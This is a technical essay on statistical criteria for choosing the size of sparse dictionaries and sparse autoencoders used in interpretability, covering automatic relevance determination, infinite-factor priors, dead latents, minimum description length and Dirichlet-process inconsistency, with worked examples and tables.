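The IBP adds latents as needed to explain the data. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) instead starts with too many components and shrinks those that the data do not support. *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes an early use of ARD, which MacKay developed with Radford Neal. The task in a 1993 competition was to predict a building's energy use from weather records. MacKay had many candidate inputs, such as humidity averaged over various periods, and some were probably irrelevant. In a finite data set even an irrelevant input correlates with the output by chance, so an ordinary neural network gives it some weight.

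MacKay gave the weights from each input a zero-mean Gaussian prior with its own precision, α. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a large α holds the weights close to zero. He set the precisions by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the data given the precisions, averaged over the weights.

His entry won by a significant margin, but how much ARD contributed is less clear. When he switched it off and continued training, the error on held-out data typically rose by 5 to 30 percent. The difference was smaller on the competition's own test data, and the networks without ARD predicted hot water use slightly better. He also used held-out error to choose between whole networks, because he had trouble computing the evidence for them.

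### One useful and one useless latent

The evidence is highest when each precision satisfies a simple condition, which also serves as an update rule:

α_new = γ / ‖μ‖²

Here μ is the posterior mean of the weights that share the precision, and γ is the number of those weights that the data determine well. If there are d weights, each with posterior variance s, then γ = d(1 − αs). When the data barely constrain a weight, s is close to the prior variance 1/α, so the weight adds almost nothing to γ.

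For a dictionary, the weights that share a precision are the d coordinates of one latent's direction. Take the earlier example with d = 4, noise of variance 1, and a candidate latent that fires with strength 1 on 100 particular tokens. As before, r is the average of what the other latents leave unexplained on those tokens. The earlier calculation fixed α at 1, and now the data will set it. The posterior has μ = 100r/(100 + α) and s = 1/(100 + α), so the update becomes

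α_new = 0.04 (100 + α) / ‖r‖²

The useful latent has ‖r‖² = 0.29, as before. For the useless latent, suppose r is pure noise with ‖r‖² = 0.02, somewhat below the average of 0.04.

| Updates | Useful: α | Useful: length of μ | Useless: α | Useless: length of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 0.47 | 202 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 0.47 | 604 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 0.46 | 1,408 | 0.009 |
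| Limit | 16 | 0.46 | infinite | 0 |

The useful latent's precision settles at 16, which gives each coordinate a prior variance of 1/16. The variances of the four coordinates add up to 0.25, the squared length of the real direction. The useless latent's precision grows without limit and its direction shrinks to zero, so we can delete it.

The cut-off between the two outcomes is at ‖r‖² = 0.04, which is exactly what noise produces on average. Noise exceeds this average fairly often, so 41 percent of latents that fit only noise would survive with four dimensions and about 49 percent with 512, although their directions would be short.

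ARD penalizes latents this lightly because it fits the width of the prior to the data, as well as the direction. It can narrow the prior around zero until a latent that fits noise incurs almost no penalty. For the useful latent, the gain in log evidence rises from 5.1 nats at α = 1 to 8.5 nats at α = 16.

MacKay cautioned against maximising the evidence over many precisions at once, since the maximum may not represent the whole distribution. He thought it safe in his case because he expected the relevance of each input to be roughly independent of the others. The relevances of latents that have split from a common parent are not independent. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, considers the extreme case of two identical components. The evidence then depends only on the sum of their prior variances, 1/α₁ + 1/α₂. It is the same whether one component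 has all the variance or two share it, so it cannot be used to decide whether to count one or two.

### From inputs to dimensions

In *Bayesian PCA*, Bishop applied ARD to principal component analysis (PCA), which is closer to our problem. PCA describes data with a few perpendicular directions of high variance, and the user normally chooses how many to keep. Bishop instead started with d − 1 directions, the most his model could use, and gave each its own precision.

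He also simplified the update by replacing γ with d, as if the data determined every weight well. This makes the cut-off stricter. In the example above it would rise from 0.04 to 0.16, and only 0.3 percent of noise latents would survive.

In one test, Bishop drew 300 points in ten dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in three directions and 0.5 in the other seven. ARD kept three directions. In another test, the standard deviations fell in even steps from 1.0 to 0.1, so there was no clear cutoff. The number of directions ARD kept then depended on the number of data points. Bishop expects this number to approach d − 1 as the data grow, because even a tiny difference in variance is detectable with enough data.

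PCA can keep at most d − 1 components, but a sparse dictionary has no such limit because it can hold many more directions than dimensions. If its possible latents also range continuously from important to barely useful, the number that ARD keeps could keep rising as the corpus grows.

### Why a prior on the decoder alone fails

A latent contributes its code times its direction to the reconstruction. This product stays the same if we multiply the direction by any positive number and divide the code by the same number. If only one of the two has a prior, training can therefore avoid the prior's penalty by rescaling both.

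If only the directions have an ARD prior, rescaling a latent can reduce the prior's penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, a latent might have a direction of length 1 and fire with strength 2. Shrinking the direction to a length of 0.01 and raising the strength to 200 makes the penalty, α‖d‖²/2 for a direction d, 10,000 times smaller. Bishop's update would then multiply α by 10,000, and pruning latents by length would delete this one even though it contributes as much as before. If only the codes have the prior, lengthening the directions and shrinking the codes reduces the penalty in the same way. Bayesian PCA avoids the problem because its codes have a fixed variance of 1 and the method averages over them.

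Sparse autoencoders usually fix the length of each direction at 1, so the separate scales must go on the codes. We can give latent k its own rate νₖ in the exponential prior from which the L1 penalty came. For given codes, the best rate is

νₖ = 1 / (average activation of latent k over all N tokens)

A latent with half the average activation therefore has twice the L1 penalty per unit of activation. This tends to push weak latents towards zero and leave strong ones alone. If we substitute the best rate into the objective, the penalty for latent k becomes N times the logarithm of its average activation, plus a constant.

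The logarithm creates a new problem because it goes to minus infinity as the activation goes to zero. If training finds a single best code for each token, as it does in sparse autoencoders, it can lower the objective without limit by switching off any latent, including useful ones. To prevent this, one has to average over the codes, as Bishop did, or give the penalty a lower bound.

Tan and Févotte (2011), in *Automatic Relevance Determination in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-Divergence*, use a floor. Their problem is a close relative of dictionary learning in which the data, directions and codes are all non-negative. Instead of fixing the length of the directions, they give each direction and its codes a common scale. In one version of their model, where the priors are halves of Gaussians, the objective is

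reconstruction error / φ + c Σₖ ln(‖dₖ‖²/2 + ‖zₖ‖²/2 + b)

Here φ is the noise level, zₖ is the vector of latent k's codes on all tokens, and c is roughly (N + d)/2. The constant b > 0 keeps the logarithm finite.

When a latent's direction and its list of codes share one scale, rescaling them can't avoid the penalty. Suppose the direction has length 1 and the list of codes has length 100. The two penalty terms, each half a squared length, add up to 5,000.5. Rescaling both to length 10 lowers the sum to 100, which is the minimum, because the sum is always at least the product of the two lengths. That product is the size of the latent's contribution, and rescaling doesn't change it. *Comparative Study of Inference Methods for Bayesian Nonnegative Matrix Factorisation* (2017) uses a similar shared scale, with K as an upper bound on the number of factors.

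Tan and Févotte report that their method recovers the correct number of components on synthetic data. They also explain why they could not use BIC: every new data point brings its own codes, so the number of parameters grows with the data, whereas BIC assumes that it is fixed. (The earlier BIC calculation for dictionaries avoided this by averaging over the codes first.)

These priors have an advantage over the L1 penalty because their logarithm discourages feature splitting. Suppose a latent has a total activation of 100, and a split divides its tokens between two latents with 50 each. The L1 penalty stays the same, but a penalty of ln(activation + 1) rises from 4.6 to 7.9, so the split must improve another part of the objective enough to offset the increase. In *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, Wipf and Nagarajan prove the related result that the original form of ARD, with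 fixed components, is equivalent to MAP estimation with a prior that approximates a count of non-zero weights more closely than the L1 norm does.

Another solution is to fix the directions' lengths and set the scale of the codes relative to the noise. *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis* (Elvira, Chainais and Dobigeon, 2017) makes the prior variance of each component's codes a multiple of the noise variance and learns the multiple from data. It uses an IBP prior for which components are active. But its directions must be perpendicular, so there can be at most d of them, which is fewer than a dictionary for activations in superposition needs.

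### Shrinkage that increases with each column

ARD still requires an upper limit on the number of components, and it gives them all the same prior. Statisticians have removed the limit in factor analysis, which explains correlated variables by a smaller set of hidden factors. Their priors allow infinitely many factors but shrink later ones more strongly toward zero, so only the first few matter.

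Grushanina (2023), in *A Review of Bayesian Methods for Infinite Factorisations*, compares several of these priors. The best known is the multiplicative gamma process, which Anirban Bhattacharya and David Dunson introduced in 2011. The precision of factor h is a running product,

τₕ = δ₁ δ₂ … δₕ

where the δs are independent draws from gamma distributions. (A further precision for each individual weight allows exceptions.) If the later δs have a mean of 3, the tenth factor has an average precision 3⁹, or about 20,000, times that of the first.

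Some settings make both the average precision and the average variance rise with each factor. Suppose the later δs have a gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and rate 1. Their mean is 1.5, so the average precision rises with each factor, as intended. But a few draws close to zero make 1/δ very large, which brings its mean to 2, so the average variance doubles with each factor. Daniele Durante pointed out this kind of problem in 2017 and gave stricter conditions, which require a shape above 2 in this case.

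Grushanina tested the prior on artificial data with 100 observations, learning the two main settings from the data:

| Variables | True number of factors | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 8 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 15 | 19.8 |
| 150 | 25 | 5.0 |

The estimates are too high in the first five cases and far too low in the last, where there are more variables than observations. They also depend on the rule for discarding factors. The sampler dropped a factor when at least 80 percent of its weights were within 0.01 of zero, and a smaller threshold improved the results in the larger cases. So a prior that formally allows any number of factors can still give an answer that depends on a hand-set threshold. The data also came from a factor model with a definite number of factors, and we can't assume the same of a neural network.

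Another weakness, identified by Sirio Legramanti and colleagues in 2020, is that the same settings control both how quickly the prior shrinks later factors and how large the active ones may be. Strong shrinkage of surplus factors therefore also constrains the useful ones. Their alternative, the cumulative shrinkage process, gives each factor either a wide prior or one concentrated near zero, with the probability of the narrow prior rising towards 1 for later factors. This lets the expected number of active factors be set separately from their size.

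For a sparse autoencoder, this ordering could put broad latents first and specific ones later. But a latent's position would then affect how strongly the prior shrinks it, and a rare feature might need much more evidence in a late position than in an earlier one.

### ARD in a trained autoencoder

Most of these methods use samplers or update rules for small data sets. *ARD-VAE* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) shows how to include ARD in neural network training. It uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders output a Gaussian distribution over codes for each input instead of a single code. A standard VAE penalises the difference between that distribution and a prior with variance fixed at 1, whereas ARD-VAE learns a separate prior variance for each coordinate of the code.

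The researchers set aside part of the training data for estimating the prior variances. At intervals they encode a sample of it and set each coordinate's prior variance to the mean square of its codes. They keep the variances fixed between updates because changing the prior at every training step would make optimisation unstable.

This distinguishes useful coordinates from useless ones. If a coordinate's distribution is the same for every input, the learned prior can match it exactly and the penalty is zero. If the encoded means have a variance of 0.99 across inputs and each distribution has a variance of 0.01, the prior variance is 1 and the average penalty is ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats per input. Such a coordinate is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by at least that much on average.

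The scale problem also affects learned prior variances. Multiplying a coordinate's codes by ten multiplies its learned prior variance by a hundred, which leaves the penalty unchanged, and the decoder can undo the scaling. A low variance alone therefore does not prove that a coordinate is unimportant. Saha and colleagues compute a separate relevance score to decide which coordinates are active.

The method also has a weight that balances reconstruction against the penalty, which they tune until reconstruction on held-out data is good enough. The number of active coordinates therefore depends on the accuracy they choose. A VAE's code is usually narrower than its input and not sparse, so success with VAEs would not necessarily carry over to a dictionary with thousands of times more latents.

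### A penalty on the largest coefficient

A method designed for sparse dictionaries appears in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*. Its objective is

‖X − D R‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + λ₂ Σₖ maxᵢ |Rₖᵢ|

where X holds one data point per column and Rₖᵢ is the coefficient of entry k on data point i. The coefficients lie between 0 and 1 and every direction has length 1, which removes the freedom to rescale. The last term is small only if an entry is weak everywhere. (The underlying probability model gives a smooth penalty that rises once the largest coefficient passes a threshold δ, and the maximum is a simpler substitute for it.)

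The paper proves a condition under which removing an entry lowers the objective:

λ₁ + λ₂ (largest coefficient / sum of coefficients) > 2η

Here η is an upper limit on how closely the entry's direction matches what the other entries leave unexplained on any data point. If the entry fires equally strongly on m data points, the fraction is 1/m. With λ₂ = 1, which the paper recommends, the last term adds 0.01 to the left-hand side for an entry that fires 100 times and almost nothing for one that fires 80,000 times. The term therefore removes entries that are both rare and weak but hardly affects a common latent that has split.

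The penalty also does not grow with the amount of data. One entry adds at most 1 to an objective whose other terms are summed over every data point. Even the BIC penalty, which does grow, was small per firing.

The paper gives a formula for the expected number of active entries under its prior, K[1 − (1 − (1 − δ)^β)^N], where β = λ₁ + 1. With the values from its experiments (K = 128, N = 20,000 and the recommended λ₁ = 1.31) and a threshold of δ = 0.99, the formula gives 49 active entries. Ten times as much data would give 127, because each entry would have more chances to exceed the threshold at least once. If this count is used to guide dictionary size, it depends on the corpus in the same way as the others.

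The experiments used 8 × 8 pixel patches from two collections of small images. The new method concentrated its activity on fewer entries than an L1 dictionary with the same settings, and the paper reports better reconstruction than earlier methods at comparable sparsity. The recommended λ₁ was within 2 percent of the best value from a grid search. Among the comparison methods, an IBP dictionary had an error of 0.119 on one collection, compared with 0.104 for a JumpReLU sparse autoencoder, so an open-ended prior did not by itself give better reconstruction. Every image experiment started with 128 entries, so a useful further test would be to start with 256 or 1,024 and check whether the number of active entries stays the same.

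### Dead latents as information or as a fault

Under ARD, an unused latent is evidence that the dictionary is larger than it needs to be. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders usually treat unused, or "dead", latents as a fault and try to revive them. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes the common remedies: resetting dead latents to new directions, sending them an artificial training signal, or adding a term to the loss that revives them.

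This practice is justified because a ReLU latent whose input is negative on every token receives no gradient, so training cannot change it even if a different direction would be useful. Chaudhry and colleagues demonstrate the problem on artificial activations made from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. All the methods they compared did well when the directions were unrelated, but TopK autoencoders lost over 95 percent of their latents when the directions shared a strong common component, with an expected cosine similarity of 0.9. The number of surviving latents would then have been a very poor estimate of the true number of directions.

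Their remedy is close to ARD. It gives each latent an L1 weight that increases, within fixed limits, as the latent's recent average activation falls. With the simplest setting, the weight is inversely proportional to the average, like the rate νₖ above. Because this would eliminate latents that start slowly, they begin with equal weights and introduce the differences gradually. They also add a squared penalty on the codes, which makes the best code less sensitive to small changes in the activation. Without this penalty, training with the adaptive weights often collapsed to degenerate solutions. In the difficult case, the combination reduced the dead share from 95 percent to about 41 percent, which still leaves hundreds of real directions without a latent.

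Reviving latents creates the opposite bias. If training resets every unused latent until it is used, the occupied count K+ will be close to K regardless of what the network contains.

One could combine the two approaches by restarting a dead latent several times in directions that the dictionary reconstructs poorly, giving it time to learn, and then applying ARD. If ARD drove the latent back to zero each time, that would be some evidence that the data don't support it. This would require more training, and failing to find a useful direction would still not prove that none exists.

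### Split latents survive

Even with better training, ARD would remove only latents that explain nothing, and a split latent nearly always explains something. With the earlier pair of close features, a single shared latent leaves a squared error of 0.05 per token. In a 512-dimensional layer with noise of variance 1, that error is tiny compared with the noise.

Yet the second latent stays on once the pair has occurred often enough. Under Bishop's stricter rule, the squared length of the average residual must exceed 4 × 512/m after m occurrences. Noise alone contributes 512/m on average, so the squared length of the real difference must exceed 3 × 512/m. If that squared length is 0.05, this takes about 31,000 occurrences, or about 3 billion tokens for a pair that appears once in 100,000 tokens.

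The calculation is the same whether the two directions are neighbouring points on a continuous feature or each stands for a combination of simpler features. In all these cases the extra latent reduces the error by more than noise would, and ARD keeps it. Whether the improvement justifies another latent depends on the rest of the model, including how it penalises the codes. ARD also creates no pressure to undo absorption, since the latents for "starts with S" and "short" are both in use.

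## Description length as a criterion for dictionary size

When a latent splits in two, the reconstruction improves slightly, but it takes more information to specify which latents are active. Minimum description length (MDL) measures both effects in bits. A message that conveys all N activations has to contain the dictionary, a code for each token, and the residuals, which are whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Under MDL, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

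The idea of choosing a model by description length goes back to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) explain in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* that when a model captures a regularity in the data, the encoded message doesn't have to repeat it, so compression indirectly measures how much regularity the model has captured.

### From probabilities to bits

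An ideal code assigns an outcome with probability P a codeword of −log₂ P bits. Choosing a code for the dictionary, the latents' activity and the residuals therefore means choosing a probability distribution for each, and the most probable combination of the three has the shortest message.

There are two ways to write such a message. A two-part code first sends the parameters, rounded to a finite precision, and then sends the data with their help. Rounding each coordinate of the dictionary to steps of about 1/√N takes about ½ log₂ N bits, which is the BIC penalty in different units. A one-part code averages over all dictionaries instead of sending one, and its length is

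−log₂ p(X | K)

which is the marginal likelihood in bits. The width with the shortest one-part message is the width with the highest evidence. In the earlier four-dimensional example, including the real direction shortens the message by 7.4 bits, and including the noise direction lengthens it by 10.5.

The two codes can penalise splitting differently. Suppose 65 latents are active on each token, and we then duplicate every latent in the dictionary. A two-part code needs an extra bit per active latent to specify which copy fires, which adds 65 bits per token. The marginal likelihood barely changes, because it sums the probabilities of all 2⁶⁵ equivalent codes. Practical MDL methods for dictionaries send one code per token, so they penalise redundant latents more than a full Bayesian calculation would.

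MDL also does not require that a true count K* exist. Ramírez and Sapiro treat probability models as tools for describing data, not as statements about how the data arose. On that view, the best K is the one that gives the shortest description.

### Dictionary learning for images

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, had already turned this into an algorithm for image patches. They encode the set of active entries by stating how many there are, then which set of that size it is. They don't know the typical size of the coefficients in advance, so they average over it, which makes the code length for the coefficients a negative log marginal likelihood.

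To encode a patch, the algorithm repeatedly adds the dictionary entry that shortens the message most, and stops when no entry shortens it further. The number of active entries therefore varies from patch to patch, and nobody has to set k. To choose the dictionary size, the algorithm starts from a maximum size and removes entries that make the average message longer.

On a database of photographs, the final dictionary had 250 entries and used 4.08 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits per pixel of a raw image. Replacing the error model with ordinary squared error during dictionary updates gave 245 entries and 4.12 bits per pixel.

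Ramírez and Sapiro call their method parameter-free and criticise Bayesian dictionary learning for lacking an objective way to compare models with different priors. This contrast seems overstated, because the marginal likelihood can be used to compare such models. Ramírez and Sapiro also set the noise variance and the settings of the averaging distributions by hand, though they report that the settings of these distributions hardly matter.

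### The message for a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply MDL to sparse autoencoders. They fix an acceptable reconstruction error and leave the residual out of the message. If each active latent's strength takes B bits and its index takes log₂ K bits, a token needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ K) bits

An open-source dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits for each active latent's strength and 14.6 bits to identify which latent it is, the bound on description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

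As they acknowledge, this comparison is not quite fair, because the dictionary explains only 93 percent of the variance. In theory, one can send 768 independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance in about 1,470 bits if the same 7 percent of the variance is lost, and in fewer bits if the variances are unequal. The dictionary's figure can also fall to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the active latents carries no information. So at equal error the dictionary's advantage is much less than a factor of four, and may not exist.

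Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They give its length as 13,993 bits per token. But specifying one of 50,257¹²⁸ sequences takes 1,999 bits, so their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. The published figure is 7 × 1,999, which suggests that they multiplied where they should have added. A length of 2,006 bits is still worse than 1,405, but by a much smaller margin.

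A dictionary that copies the training set is a harder case, because with 8 billion tokens the index of the right entry takes only 33 bits. This would be the shortest code if the bits needed to send the dictionary were not counted. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* leaves them out, on the grounds that they are few per token when spread over a large corpus. That is reasonable when K stays fixed as the corpus grows. But a copied training set grows with the corpus, and each entry is used for only one token, so sending it adds 5,376 bits per token. If the message leaves out the dictionary, only testing on held-out data can rule out memorisation.

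### A minimum on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The autoencoders used a version of TopK that selects the strongest activations across a batch of images. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance for the error on test images, here a mean squared error of 0.0150.
2. Train autoencoders with different widths and L0 values that all reach it.
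3. Round the active strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows. About 5 bits per strength changed the error by only 0.0001.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code needs for them, and add up the entropies.
5. Pick the autoencoder with the smallest total.

The description was shortest at an intermediate L0, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries needed many active latents, whose strengths took up most of the message, and these latents were small fragments of digits. In wider dictionaries, most of the message specified which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits from the data.

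This result is encouraging, since strokes are a sensible way to describe digits. But it is only one result, at one tolerance, and it comes from the pixels of simple images rather than the activations of a network. Some of the autoencoders overfit and had to stop training early, so part of the rise at large widths could reflect the small data set.

### When doubling the dictionary pays

For a dictionary of 24,576 latents with L0 = 65 and B = 7, the bound is 65 × 21.58 = 1,403 bits per token. Doubling the width adds one bit to every index. The message gets shorter only if the new L0 satisfies

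new L0 × 22.58 < 1,403

which means an L0 below 62.1. Doubling therefore pays if L0 falls by about three at the same error. In general L0 has to fall by a fraction 1/(B + log₂ K + 1), or 4.4 percent here. With the tighter code that ignores the order of the latents, removing one saves fewer bits, and L0 has to fall by about four.

This condition is easy to meet. We can estimate how L0 trades against width from the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, although that is a different network. At a width of 24,576 and k = 65, the law gives an error of 0.44. Doubling the width gives the same error with k at about 39, which lowers the bound from 1,403 bits to about 880. The bound is still falling at 16 million latents, the widest dictionary in their study, though k is about 6 by then and the law may not hold there. A minimum may exist at some larger width, but for these activations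 the criterion would have given no reason to train a smaller dictionary than compute allowed.

Sending the additional directions hardly affects the decision. At 7 bits per coordinate, 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions take 132 million bits, or 0.017 bits per token over 8 billion tokens. The longer indices take nearly 4,000 times as many bits. The two amounts would be equal only for a corpus of about 2 million tokens. The Indian buffet process had the same imbalance, since a latent's penalty came almost entirely from specifying when it fires.

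Some methods add a larger penalty for each dictionary entry and justify it in terms of description length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* interprets its penalty on each entry's largest coefficient as a penalty for introducing that entry. But the size of the penalty depends on the experimenter's settings, not on how many bits it takes to send a direction. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) reports that, on a set of small images, a similar penalty concentrates activity on fewer entries, with better reconstruction than an L1 penalty. It infers that the description is shorter, which is plausible, but counting the bits would be a more direct test.

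### Splitting depends on what the code assumes

MDL does discourage some splitting that sparsity rewards. In a toy case from Ayonrinde and colleagues, two on-off features, A and B, sometimes occur together. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0. The table gives the description lengths when A and B each occur on 10 percent of tokens.

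| Tokens with both A and B | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits per token with two | Bits per token with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

If features A and B are independent, the unsplit dictionary gives the shorter description length. The split dictionary gives the shorter one once A and B occur together about two and a half times as often as they would by chance, a correlation of only 0.16. Related concepts in text are often more strongly correlated than that.

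Like the Indian buffet process, description length favors splitting here because the code treats latents as independent. In the last row, a code that used the dependence between latents would need 0.848 bits for either dictionary, since both describe the same four possible events.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest one such improvement for hierarchies. Since every bird is an animal, the message can include "bird" only when "animal" is on. This is always shorter than sending separate latents for birds and other animals, even though it has a higher L0. It corresponds to the earlier prior in which a child can fire only with its parent, and likewise removes the incentive for absorption.

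They also require the explanation of several latents together to be the sum of the separate explanations, because people have to understand latents one at a time. This rules out powerful nonlinear decoders, which could compress the activations further. Their criterion is therefore the shortest message within a class that people might be able to read, and the choice of class, made before seeing any data, affects the answer.

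### The total information metric

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had earlier proposed a similar idea, defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. The researchers sorted the entries of the code and the dictionary into 100-bin histograms, computed how many bits an ideal encoding of them would need, and called the sum the total information.

They tested the criterion on sparse vectors with a known number of factors, projected at random into 32 dimensions. They varied the penalty and the dictionary size, and plotted error against total information. Dictionaries of the correct size gave the best trade-offs, and the curves seemed to "bounce" there. They wrote that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence for real features.

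Bricken and colleagues then found that total information was a poor guide on language model activations, where it could favour dense codes over much sparser ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues nevertheless describe the minimum they found on MNIST as a similar bounce on non-synthetic data.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The MNIST autoencoders all had the same error, while Bricken and colleagues compared runs with different errors, where the total description length depends on how many bits a given reduction in error is worth. The codes also differed. The earlier metric used histograms whose range ran up to the largest entry in any experiment. If the later metric used the same histograms, weak activations would have fallen into the same bin as zero and taken almost no bits to encode. That would favour dense codes with many weak activations, although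 Bricken and colleagues do not give this as the reason.

Still, their result counts against the broader proposal in *Interpretability as Compression* that description length could stand in for human ratings of interpretability. The MNIST evidence for that proposal is an impression of a few sets of latents. The closest attempt on a language model, where researchers most need such a measure, failed. A fair test would train language-model dictionaries of many widths to the same error, compute their description lengths with a code for each latent, and have people rate the latents without knowing the lengths.

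### Blocks instead of single directions

So far, every entry in the message has been a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to evaluate that choice too. Its dictionaries consist of G blocks of b directions each. A block is active or inactive as a whole, and an active block can contribute any point in the subspace its directions span. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is roughly the case b = 1.

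If k blocks are active, their message for an activation has the length

log₂ (number of ways to choose k blocks from G) + code + residual + dictionary / N

where "code" covers the coordinates inside the active blocks. Blocks save on the first term. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes 497. In return, the message has to include all three coordinates of every active block, whether or not they are useful.

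To decide how much error to allow, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and checked when simple classifiers trained on them got worse. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until 20 percent of the variance was gone, but depth estimation got worse once the loss exceeded about 10 percent.

Fel and colleagues then trained 288 dictionaries of three designs on DINOv3 activations. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so it could not be used to choose the best dictionary, but description length could. In the design whose directions within a block are perpendicular, description length was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions, which beat single directions at every width and sparsity tested. In a second design with unconstrained directions, the best block size was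 one to three dimensions. In both designs, the best block size fell as the dictionary widened. The minima were shallow, and they are more confident in the advantage of blocks than in any particular block size.

A separate measurement agrees with this. When they gave blocks 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three of them effectively.

We would expect this if features are often continuous, as in the tiling explanation of splitting. In Inception-v1, one block covered curves of every orientation, which an ordinary dictionary had split among many latents. The count also depends on whether the unit is a block or a direction. A dictionary with 8,192 three-dimensional blocks has 24,576 directions, and description length gives no reason to treat the larger number as the number of features. These results are for vision models, and the same analysis of a language model could favour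 a different block size.

### What moves the minimum

The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues show how much the preferred width can depend on how error is treated. The table gives the bound for their eight dictionaries, with B = 7, and adds the description length of the residual, coded as Gaussian noise at a fixed fine precision. The last two columns give the change in total message length relative to the smallest dictionary, one for a residual spread evenly over all 768 dimensions and the other for a residual that occupies only half of them.

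| Dictionary size | Bits for the code | Change in message, residual in 768 dimensions | Change in message, residual in 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 695 | −2 | +55 |
| 3,072 | 788 | +3 | +103 |
| 6,144 | 858 | −10 | +132 |
| 12,288 | 904 | −25 | +148 |
| 24,576 | 926 | −54 | +144 |
| 49,152 | 958 | −75 | +149 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | −30 | +211 |

The best dictionary has 49,152 latents under the first assumption and 768 under the second. The second assumption halves the number of dimensions, so a given percentage fall in error saves half as many bits. That saving is always smaller than the number of bits added by the longer codes that a larger dictionary needs.

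If we instead set an error tolerance and leave out the residual, the shortest message always comes from the narrowest dictionary that meets the tolerance, because the code gets longer as the dictionary gets wider. A squared-error tolerance of 2.0 selects 3,072 latents, and a tolerance of 1.4 selects 24,576. These dictionaries all had the same sparsity penalty. A proper search would also vary L0 at each width, as in the MNIST experiment, and that could change the numbers considerably.

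The precision of the strengths has less influence. In the doubling calculation, changing B from 7 bits to 3 raises the required fall in L0 from 2.9 to 3.5, and changing it to 16 lowers it to 2.1. The amount of data has almost no influence once the corpus reaches billions of tokens, so the chosen width need not keep growing with the corpus as it did under the crude BIC estimate. This stability requires someone to decide how much of the residual matters. For a language model, one could follow Fel and colleagues and degrade the activations until the model's next-token predictions suffer, but the resulting tolerance would be specific to that use of the activations.

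## Does the posterior find the true number?

Description length ranks dictionary sizes whether or not the network has a definite number of features. If a finite number K* of features generated the activations, a prior over K is also supposed to give a posterior that concentrates on K* as the corpus grows. Statisticians call this consistency for the count. Most theorems about it concern simpler models than dictionaries, so we have to check which parts carry over.

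### One Gaussian, more than one cluster

The simplest case is a mixture model, in which each data point comes from exactly one component, whereas a token activates many latents. The Dirichlet process mixture is the counterpart of the Indian buffet process and has infinitely many components. Data point i joins an existing cluster of m points with probability m/(i − 1 + α), or starts a new cluster with probability α/(i − 1 + α). Researchers who use it to count components report the number of clusters in the data, which corresponds to K+.

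Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, applied the model to about the easiest data possible. Every point comes from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so the right answer is one cluster. The model has the correct variance, a standard Gaussian prior on each cluster's mean, and α = 1. They first prove that the posterior probability of one cluster is at most 0.74 in the limit, so it cannot approach 1, and then prove that it goes to 0.

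We can see why by comparing the single cluster with partitions that split off a few points. The prior probability of a single cluster of n points is 1/n. Splitting off one particular point has prior probability 1/(n(n − 1)), but there are n points to choose from, so together these partitions have about the same prior probability as the single cluster. Giving a point its own cluster makes some points more probable and others less, by a factor that averages exactly 1, so these partitions also have about as much posterior probability as the single cluster. Those with a pair split off have half as much, those with a triple a third, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound as n increases, so the single cluster's share of the posterior shrinks to zero.

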